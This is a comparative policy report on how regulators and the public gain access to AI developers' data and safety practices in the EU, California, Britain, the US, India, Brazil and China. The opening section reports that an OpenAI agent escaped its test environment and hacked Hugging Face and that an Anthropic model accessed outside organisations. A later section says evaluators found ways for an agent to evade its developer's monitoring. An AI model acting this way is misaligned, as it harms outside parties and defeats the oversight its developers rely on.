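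Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the AI Office's first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevent model theft and monitor use, and how much access they give outside evaluators. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine.

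Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests connected with two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered some documents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic Over Agents* (2026) adds that the AI Office sent its requests because it found these documents insufficient. A member of the public who reached the same conclusion could not have required the companies to provide more.

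The limits of the Office's powers are uncertain. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents at all. Many of the duties apply to models on the EU market, but a model can cause damage while its developer is still testing it. By early December, the Office did not appear to have announced a fine or an evaluation of its own.

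Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that access alone would not be enough, because developers still decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing. A company might accurately report that a model passed 200 tests without explaining why it stopped there. Martino Lena suggests a public list of such choices, so that outsiders could compare how companies make them.

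Most of what the Office learns will remain confidential. This makes it easier for companies to hand over sensitive material, but the public will have to judge the Office largely by its decisions.

### California's law on training data

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets since January 2026. *Civil Code section 3111* lists twelve topics for the summary, including who owns the datasets or where they came from, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, when the developer collected the data, and whether it cleaned them. The law applies to systems released since 2022 that are publicly available to Californians, regardless of the developer's size. It does not require developers to list domain names or individual works.

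The law contains no penalty of its own. It would probably be enforced through the state's general law against unfair competition, according to a legislative analysis cited in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

Elon Musk's xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025. It argues that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, takes trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. xAI says that even a partial list of sources could show competitors which data to collect. California replies that the required summaries are ordinary facts about a product and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. A brief supporting the state, described in the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), compares the summaries to ingredient labels and notes that xAI has already published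 one without apparent harm.

On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend California's training data disclosure law. The judge said xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November, and developers must comply in the meantime.

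If the court decides that a state needs an exceptionally strong reason to make AI companies publish facts about their products, companies could use the same argument to challenge safety disclosure requirements as well as those covering training data. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear this outcome. A decision based only on xAI's trade secrets would probably do less damage.

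Supporters also defend AB 2013 as a safety measure. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done so. But AB 2013 would not help them much, because a developer could comply by stating that it filtered its data for safety, without showing that the filter caught the dangerous material.

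### California's law on frontier safety

A second Californian law, SB 53, deals with safety directly. It took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

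Some information goes only to the state. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The largest developers must also send that office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

SB 53 does not require an independent audit, and companies may redact trade secrets from what they publish. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. A company with $40 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much about every 13 minutes. The law's more important effect may be to make developers write down what they intend to do. A large developer that breaks its own published framework violates the law, so an employee or journalist who notices the breach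 can cite a specific promise.

### Platform data for researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets outside researchers apply to a national authority for internal data from online platforms and search engines. It applies to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. The data must help the researchers study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or to children's health. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. If the authority approves the project, the platform has to provide the data or propose another way to meet the request.

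Detailed rules for these applications took effect only in October 2025. Article 40 separately gives researchers access to data that are already public on a platform. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access.

Researchers can use Article 40 to study AI where it operates inside a large platform. They might request data on how images made with Grok spread on X, or on how an algorithm recommends videos to teenagers. They would have a much weaker case for demanding Grok's training records, because Article 40 was written for risks that arise from the platform.

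The act also requires each of these platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. The AI Act does not require such an audit for general-purpose models.

### Access that developers choose to give

AI companies often grant outsiders the deepest access voluntarily. In 2026, for example, outside evaluators tested one leading developer's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found ways for an agent to avoid it.

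A reader of a training-data summary could not have found such weaknesses. The AI Office might have, but only if it knew what to ask and had people able to run the tests. Voluntary evaluators can also start sooner, since a developer that wants its system tested has no reason to dispute jurisdiction.

But the developer chooses which evaluators to invite and what they may examine. It can also refuse another evaluation after an embarrassing report, and evaluators who hope to return may soften their criticism. Legal duties can make refusal harder. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, companies that sign the safety chapter agree to use independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions, and the AI Office has begun asking developers how much access those evaluators get.

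| Source of access | What it opens | Who sees it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act summary | A general account of training data | Everyone | AI Office |
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Documents, the model and possibly its source code | AI Office and experts it appoints | AI Office |
| AB 2013 | An account of datasets on twelve topics | Everyone | Probably the state, under unfair competition law |
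| SB 53 | Safety frameworks and risk summaries | Everyone | California's attorney general |
| SB 53 | Incident reports and risks from internal use | State officials | California's attorney general |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Platform data on systemic risks | Approved researchers | National authorities and the Commission |
| Voluntary evaluation | Whatever the developer agrees to | Evaluators it selects | Nobody, apart from any contract |

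### Who acts on a disclosure?

Defenders of data rights can reply that publishing information achieves little unless someone has a reason to use it and a right to act on it. The AI Act partly reflects this view. According to its recitals, the training-data summary should help people with legitimate interests to exercise and enforce their rights, which mostly come from copyright and data protection law.

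If a developer named the forum where Marta posted about her back injury as a source of training data, she could send the developer the address of her post, ask for a copy of her data and object to further training. The forum's owner could reserve its copyright or demand a licence. Without such rights, Marta and the owner would learn that the developer had used the forum but could only complain about it. If the developer instead wrote "community and general-interest sites", they might not know they had a claim.

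Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, doubts that a fuller list of a dataset's contents would be enough, because people still would not know why the developer chose that material or how they could contest the choice. For instance, outsiders do not know how the web crawlers run by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic select pages. Research on other crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-connected websites in English. Orr wants developers to explain how they made these decisions. However, even a good explanation would not give speakers of a neglected language any power to change them.

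People can also use data rights to put pressure on a regulator that does nothing. Under the GDPR, they can go to court if a data protection authority fails to deal with their complaint. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers, but the AI Act gives ordinary complainants no comparable right to make the office act. Californians also cannot sue a developer under SB 53 for ignoring its own safety framework.

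This reply is much less persuasive where an agency inspects a model itself. If AI Office experts found that a model gave dangerous help with biological weapons, the Office could order changes even if no member of the public had read any disclosures. It would not have got that power from an access request or a copyright licence.

Disclosure can also help people who have no personal claim. The AI Accountability Lab did not need rights in any training data to find that summaries were missing, publicise this and share its findings with the AI Office. The Commission has since contacted developers that had not published a summary. But the Lab could not make OpenAI name any of the websites it scraped, whereas a website owner with a copyright claim might persuade a court to order OpenAI to do so.

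## How do other jurisdictions compare with the EU?

People's ability to act on a disclosure also depends on where they live. Britain and Brazil have data protection laws that closely resemble the GDPR. The United States relies on state laws and lawsuits, India is phasing in a law based mainly on consent, and China combines personal rights with property rights for companies. These systems are easier to compare by asking who holds rights over data, who may act for a group, who may inspect a developer, and what a named AI company has actually given up.

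### Britain after *Lloyd v Google*

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, so people there have much the same rights as Marta. Parliament amended those rights in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Most of the changes took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator.

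The act adds a legal ground called "recognised legitimate interests" for purposes such as preventing crime. Organisations relying on it can skip the balancing test, as Wiggin's *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* explains. AI training is not on the list, so developers must still weigh people's interests. The act also relaxes the rules on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. Under a third change, organisations need only make a reasonable and proportionate search for someone's data. A developer could cite that limit to avoid searching a scraped dataset for one person's posts.

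The ICO could already audit a company, and it can now also summon people to interviews and make the company pay for a report by an approved expert. Such a report on a training run might reveal far more than the ICO's own staff could find, but the public would have no right to read it.

Groups seeking compensation get much less help. The consumer campaigner Richard Lloyd sued Google on behalf of more than four million iPhone users, alleging that it had secretly tracked their browsing in 2011 and 2012. He suggested damages of £750 each, or about £3 billion in total, without examining any individual's case. The UK Supreme Court rejected the claim in November 2021 because the Data Protection Act 1998, which applied at the time of the alleged tracking, required each person to show financial loss or distress, and losing control of their data was not enough.

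The Court left open a two-stage route, in which a representative first asks for a declaration that the company broke the law and individuals then claim damages. But whoever finances the first stage earns nothing from a declaration, and few people would sue for a few hundred pounds in the second. The GDPR has since replaced the 1998 act, but each person's loss is still difficult to measure.

A claim against an AI company faced a similar difficulty. In 2015 a London hospital trust, the Royal Free, gave Google's DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients for an app that detects kidney injury. Andrew Prismall sued on behalf of all the patients for misuse of private information. To avoid examining every record, he had to base the claim on the least serious case in the group. In December 2024 the Court of Appeal held that a patient in that position might have no claim, so the whole action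 failed.

In the UK, non-profit bodies can act for people who give them a mandate, but the government decided in 2021 not to let them act without one. Competition law does allow some claims without a mandate. In 2024 a tribunal allowed a claim to proceed on behalf of about 46 million Facebook users, who are included unless they opt out. The claim alleges that Meta abused its market power to make them hand over data.

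The ICO has obtained more from AI developers than British courts have. In 2025 it began supervising 11 companies, which it chose for their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the British market and their use of higher-risk training data. According to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026), in October 2026 the ICO named ten that had changed their practices or promised to: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, DeepSeek, Cohere and Stability AI. The changes include clearer explanations of how the companies use people's data, easier ways to exercise data rights and tougher checks on safeguards. The ICO is formally investigating the 11th company, xAI, over Grok.

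That total includes promises as well as finished changes, so it overstates what people have gained so far. The ICO is monitoring whether the companies keep their promises. It also says that current training practices make it hard for developers to comply with British law, and it has raised the problem with the government. Although it doubts that the industry can comply, the ICO has sought improvements instead of ordering the training to stop. Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, adds that the ICO has questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent tests and uses of AI agents, and is preparing a statutory code on AI.

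### The doctors who stopped Foresight

British doctors got a faster result over Foresight, an AI model that predicts a patient's next medical event much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Researchers at two London universities were training it on the records of about 57 million people in England, with direct identifiers removed. In mid-2025, a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that the project used family doctors' data that had been collected for Covid-19 research. According to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, NHS England, which runs the country's health service, agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it. In July 2026, NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* still described the project as paused.

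The committee had advantages over a patient because it already met NHS England regularly and spoke for doctors who are legally responsible for their patients' records (RCGP, 2025). This responsibility made the doctors similar to the trustees of a data trust, although patients had not appointed them.

Patients have learned little from the pause. medConfidential (2025), a group that campaigns on medical privacy, complained to the ICO that a public register of data uses did not describe the project. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the group says that the researchers had no results checked for release before the pause, so it asks what they based their public claims of success on. It adds that the investigation's report seems not to be public. medConfidential is a determined critic of the project, but a patient who wanted to judge its claims would need that report. Foresight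 was also a public project on NHS England's own computers, and a committee of doctors could do much less about a company that had already copied the records.

### America's lawsuits and deletion orders

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Separate federal acts protect health, credit and children's data, and about twenty states have general laws of their own. California's is among the strongest. Residents can ask a business for their data, have it deleted and stop its sale. They may also appoint an agent to make these requests, a right that is less certain under the GDPR. But they can sue only over certain data breaches and must rely on the state to enforce everything else.

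California's definition of personal information leaves out most of what people publish about themselves. A Californian who posted on an open forum would probably have no right under the state's privacy law to have the post removed from a training set. But a 2024 amendment confirms that an AI system can contain personal information if it can output it, so Californians may have a clearer claim over a finished model than over the scraped text.

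California's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, has made the individual right to deletion much easier to use. Its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) sends a single request to over 600 data brokers, which CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) defines as businesses that gather and sell information people did not give them directly. The platform turns people's details into codes, and since 1 August 2026 brokers have had to compare the codes with their records and delete any matches within 45 days, as CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains.

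Before DROP, a Californian had to write to each broker. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* found that about a quarter of the brokers reported receiving no deletion requests. MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026) reports that more than 500,000 people had registered with DROP by late August 2026. Brokers face a fine of $200 per request for each day they fail to delete, so one that ignored 10,000 valid requests for 30 days could owe $60 million. The right still belongs to each person, but nobody has to organise a campaign because the state collects the requests and penalises brokers that ignore them.

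DROP has little direct effect on AI developers, however. A company that scrapes the web for its own training and does not sell the data is probably not a broker. The platform may reduce what developers can buy from brokers, but 500,000 people are only about 1.3% of California's population, and the platform does not recall data that developers have already bought. From 2028, independent auditors must check how every broker handles deletion requests, but they will not check how its customers train models.

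The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has made companies delete models. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo storage company that had allegedly misled users about facial recognition and kept the pictures of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those pictures and the facial recognition models it had built with users' photographs, and confirm this under penalty of perjury. The FTC obtained similar terms in 2022 from WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over a diet app that collected children's data without their parents' permission, and in 2023 from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

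A company may treat a fine as a business expense, but a deletion order takes away what it gained by breaking the law. The FTC does not appear to have used this remedy against a general-purpose model. A large developer would have much more to lose than Everalbum and would probably fight the order in court. The FTC would also need to show that the developer had deceived people or treated them unfairly, which is harder if the developer scraped public pages and had promised nothing to the people who wrote them. People can complain to the FTC but cannot make it act.

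Americans can often go to court instead. An American class action can include everyone affected unless they opt out, and the parties must exchange relevant evidence before trial, which is how the authors suing Anthropic saw its internal records. A biometric privacy law in Illinois lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation without proving any loss, which Lloyd could not do in Britain. In 2022 the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups used the Illinois law to reach a settlement with Clearview AI, which had built a face search engine from billions of scraped photographs. Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private buyers nationwide. It could still sell to police in most states, so the settlement would not have protected someone like Ben.

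Federal agencies can also demand information. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children. The federal government relies on companies' promises for independent safety audits. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment in September 2026 that includes such audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it "morally binding", which suggests that an outsider could do little if a company broke it. California's AB 2013 and SB 53 impose legal duties, but neither requires an audit.

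### India's consent managers

India relies on consent more than the EU does. Its Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 has no general ground of legitimate interests, so a company needs consent unless its use appears on a short list of exceptions. But the act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves. A developer would normally need consent to train on someone's private messages, but the act would not restrict training on their public posts.

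Most of the act is not yet in force. King Stubb & Kasiva, an Indian law firm, says the main provisions take effect on 13 May 2027 and notes that constitutional challenges are pending before the Supreme Court. Under the rules, the provisions on registering consent managers take effect earlier, on 13 November 2026. Consent managers are a new type of intermediary, which Bisani describes in *India's Consent Manager Framework*.

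Under India's DPDP Act, a consent manager gives a person one place to grant, review and withdraw consent. It must act on that person's behalf and is meant to be "data blind", passing on permissions without seeing the data, according to ELP's *Consent Manager under the DPDP Act* (2026). Its duty resembles a trustee's, but the act gives it no role in negotiating terms. If a million users of one service withdrew consent on the same day, a developer might lose valuable private data. The manager could make withdrawing easy, but it could not bind the users to a common demand or negotiate the terms of their return. Their withdrawal would also not affect training on public posts.

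India's rules on audits may do more for oversight. From May 2027, companies the government designates as "significant" must have an independent audit and carry out an impact assessment every year. They must also check that their algorithms are unlikely to endanger people's rights, and report the main findings to the Data Protection Board. If the government designated a large AI developer, the Board would learn something about its systems without waiting for a complaint. Individuals have less reason to complain than in Europe, because the act offers them no compensation and lets the Board fine them up to 10,000 rupees for a false or frivolous complaint.

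In 2020 a government committee chaired by the Infosys co-founder Kris Gopalakrishnan had proposed a much more collective approach, giving communities rights in non-personal data, such as anonymised records from ride-hailing companies. Under the plan, a public body or non-profit acting as a trustee could request valuable datasets from companies for the community's benefit. Residents whose streets filled with traffic because of navigation software might have had a claim to the data behind the software, even if none of the data identified them.

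Companies objected to sharing datasets they had paid to build, and critics doubted that a ministry acting as trustee would represent the community. The government's 2022 draft policy focused on its own datasets instead, and the 2023 act covers only personal data. Even if adopted, the plan might not have helped oversight, because its main purpose was to make data available to Indian businesses and public services. Communities could have ended up supplying AI developers with data without gaining any right to inspect those developers.

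No AI developer is publicly known to have changed its practices because of India's data protection act. India's proposed licence for AI training and the main Indian lawsuit against OpenAI are both based on copyright law.

### Brazil's order against Meta

Brazil's general data protection law gives individuals rights similar to those in the GDPR and recognises legitimate interests as a legal basis for processing personal data. Brazil's rules for groups are more generous than the EU's. Brazilian consumer law protects "diffuse" rights, which belong to an indeterminate set of people and cannot be divided among them. Public prosecutors and consumer associations can sue to protect these rights without anyone's mandate, and courts can award collective damages that go into a public fund.

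In 2018 the consumer association Idec used this procedure against the operator of a São Paulo metro line. The operator's advertising screens had cameras that estimated passengers' age, sex and emotions. The operator said the cameras identified nobody, but a court ordered it to stop using them and later awarded damages. Idec did not have to find passengers who could each prove a loss, a requirement that would have been a serious obstacle in Britain.

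In Brazil, one person's request for an explanation can also lead to a wider inspection. If a company cites trade secrets to refuse to explain an automated decision, the data protection authority, the ANPD, may audit the system for discrimination. In the EU, a regulator or court that examines a trade secret in such a dispute normally decides only what the individual may see.

On 2 July 2024, in its best-known action against an AI developer, the ANPD used its ordinary supervisory powers to suspend Meta's use of personal data to train generative AI. According to the Brazilian law firm Campos Thomaz (2024), the order covered all of Meta's products and also protected people who did not use them. Meta had to submit a signed declaration that it had stopped. Azevedo Sette's *AI and Personal Data* explains that the ANPD saw an imminent risk of serious harm, including to children, and thought Meta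 had described the benefits of AI only vaguely and had left non-users especially poorly informed.

The fine for disobeying was 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day, an amount Meta earned in revenue roughly every two seconds that year. The suspension probably mattered far more, because it kept Meta from using data from one of its largest markets. Meta also withdrew its generative AI tools from Brazil during the dispute, according to a Reuters report in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil*.

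The ANPD first upheld the suspension, then lifted it on 30 August after accepting a compliance plan. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced suspension of preventive measures and approval of compliance plan* lists the main terms. Meta would notify Facebook and Instagram users, explain more precisely how it used their data for AI, and tell them about their right to object. It also agreed not to use the data of under-18s until the ANPD had finished its investigation. The ANPD obtained these terms in about two months, but it did not obtain public access to Meta's training records, and Meta could resume training on adults' data.

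### China's registered rights

Under China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, individuals can request, correct and delete their data. Companies may use already public information within reasonable limits, unless the person refuses. If a company infringes many people's rights, public prosecutors and certain designated organisations can sue it.

A separate Chinese policy from 2022 divides economic rights in data into the right to hold data, the right to process and use them, and the right to trade in the resulting products, according to China IPR's *Data as Intellectual Property* (2026). For example, a hospital might hold patients' records while a technology company has the right to process them and sell a dataset based on them, but none of these rights gives the patients a vote on the arrangement.

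China is now building systems to register data property rights. The National Data Administration issued trial guidelines in July 2026. USITO's *NDA released the Guidelines for Data Property Rights Registration (Trial)* describes them as a way of turning general policy into working rules. The National Law Review noted that an April draft created no new right of enforcement, but that a company might list a registered dataset on its balance sheet or use it to secure a loan. The system is mainly meant to create a market in data. Ji (2026), in *The Legal Construction of Data Property Rights*, calls it the most ambitious attempt so far to combine privacy, national security and the economic use of data, but concludes that neither China, the EU nor the US has found a fully satisfactory balance.

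The Chinese state has much more access to AI developers than the public does. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must, on request, explain the sources, size and types of their training data, how they labelled the data and how their algorithms work, and must give inspectors technical help. Under a technical standard published in 2024, developers should check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% of these should be free of forbidden content. Forbidden content includes political material, so the same inspection can enforce censorship as well as safety. The public can see which services have registered but not the underlying assessments.

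Viljoen's Waterorg was legitimate because residents could influence what it did. Chinese citizens have much less influence over the authorities that inspect AI developers, so China's system is state control of data without the public say that supporters of collective rights usually want. Public pressure still works occasionally. In November 2023, without an order from any regulator, Kingsoft apologised and promised not to train AI on users' documents after people noticed that the privacy policy of its WPS Office software appeared to allow it.

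### The six jurisdictions side by side

| Jurisdiction | Who holds rights over data? | Who may act for a group? | Who may inspect a developer? | What has a named AI company given up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Individuals | Mandated non-profits, consumer bodies and, in some states, non-profits without a mandate | Data protection regulators and the AI Office | OpenAI improved its notices and opt-outs; X suspended training of Grok on personal data |
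| United Kingdom | Individuals | Mandated non-profits; representatives in competition claims | The ICO | Ten developers changed their practices or promised to |
| United States | Individuals, mainly under state law | Class representatives; agents making requests in California | The FTC, state agencies and parties to lawsuits | Everalbum deleted models; Clearview stopped most private sales |
| India | Individuals, mostly from May 2027 | No special body; consent managers serve one person at a time | The Data Protection Board, mostly from May 2027 | Nothing known under the data protection act |
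| Brazil | Individuals; the public in the case of diffuse rights | Public prosecutors and consumer associations | The ANPD | Meta paused training, notified users and excluded minors for a time |
| China | Individuals hold personal rights; companies hold economic rights | Public prosecutors and designated organisations | State authorities | Kingsoft renounced training on users' documents after public criticism |

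The last column is not a score for individual or collective rights, as Meta's AI training shows. In June 2024 the company paused its plans in the EU, as the DPC, the Irish regulator, confirms, and in Britain at the ICO's request. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *Data protection authorities and AI* (2024) reports that Meta resumed in Britain after changing its objection process, and dates Brazil's suspension to July. The delay was about three months in Britain, two in Brazil and 11 in the EU. All three places gave individuals similar rights and accepted legitimate interests as a possible ground. Much of the extra delay in the EU arose because the DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion, which took until December.

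Court procedure can matter as much as the data rights themselves. The iPhone tracking that led to Lloyd's failed claim cost Google $22.5 million in a 2012 settlement with the FTC and another $17 million in a settlement with American states. American iPhone users had no stronger general rights over their data, but the FTC could act because Google had broken the terms of an earlier settlement, and state attorneys general did not need to prove each user's loss.

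A developer's location affects whether anyone can enforce a decision. European regulators have fined Clearview more than €90 million in total, but the company has no European office and has resisted their authority. The ICO spent years in British tribunals arguing over whether it had jurisdiction to fine Clearview £7.5 million. The Illinois plaintiffs could sue an American company in an American court. But location is not decisive, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek was among the ten companies that made commitments to the ICO.

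Budgets and priorities also complicate the comparison. The ICO has around 1,000 staff, more than three times as many as Ireland's regulator, but issued only four fines to private companies under data protection law in one financial year, according to Open Rights Group's *Alternative ICO Annual Report* (2024). However, the ICO covers a much larger economy and also enforces freedom of information law, and Open Rights Group is a campaign organisation that wants the ICO to be stricter. Counting fines leaves out changes that regulators negotiate, and Ireland has collected very little of the fines it has imposed.

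Comparing cases within one country removes some of these differences. In England, Prismall's claim against DeepMind on behalf of 1.6 million patients failed in court, while a committee of doctors halted Foresight without suing. Both disputes concerned NHS records. But Prismall wanted compensation from a company for something it had already done, while the doctors wanted a public body to suspend an ongoing project, which is much easier to concede.
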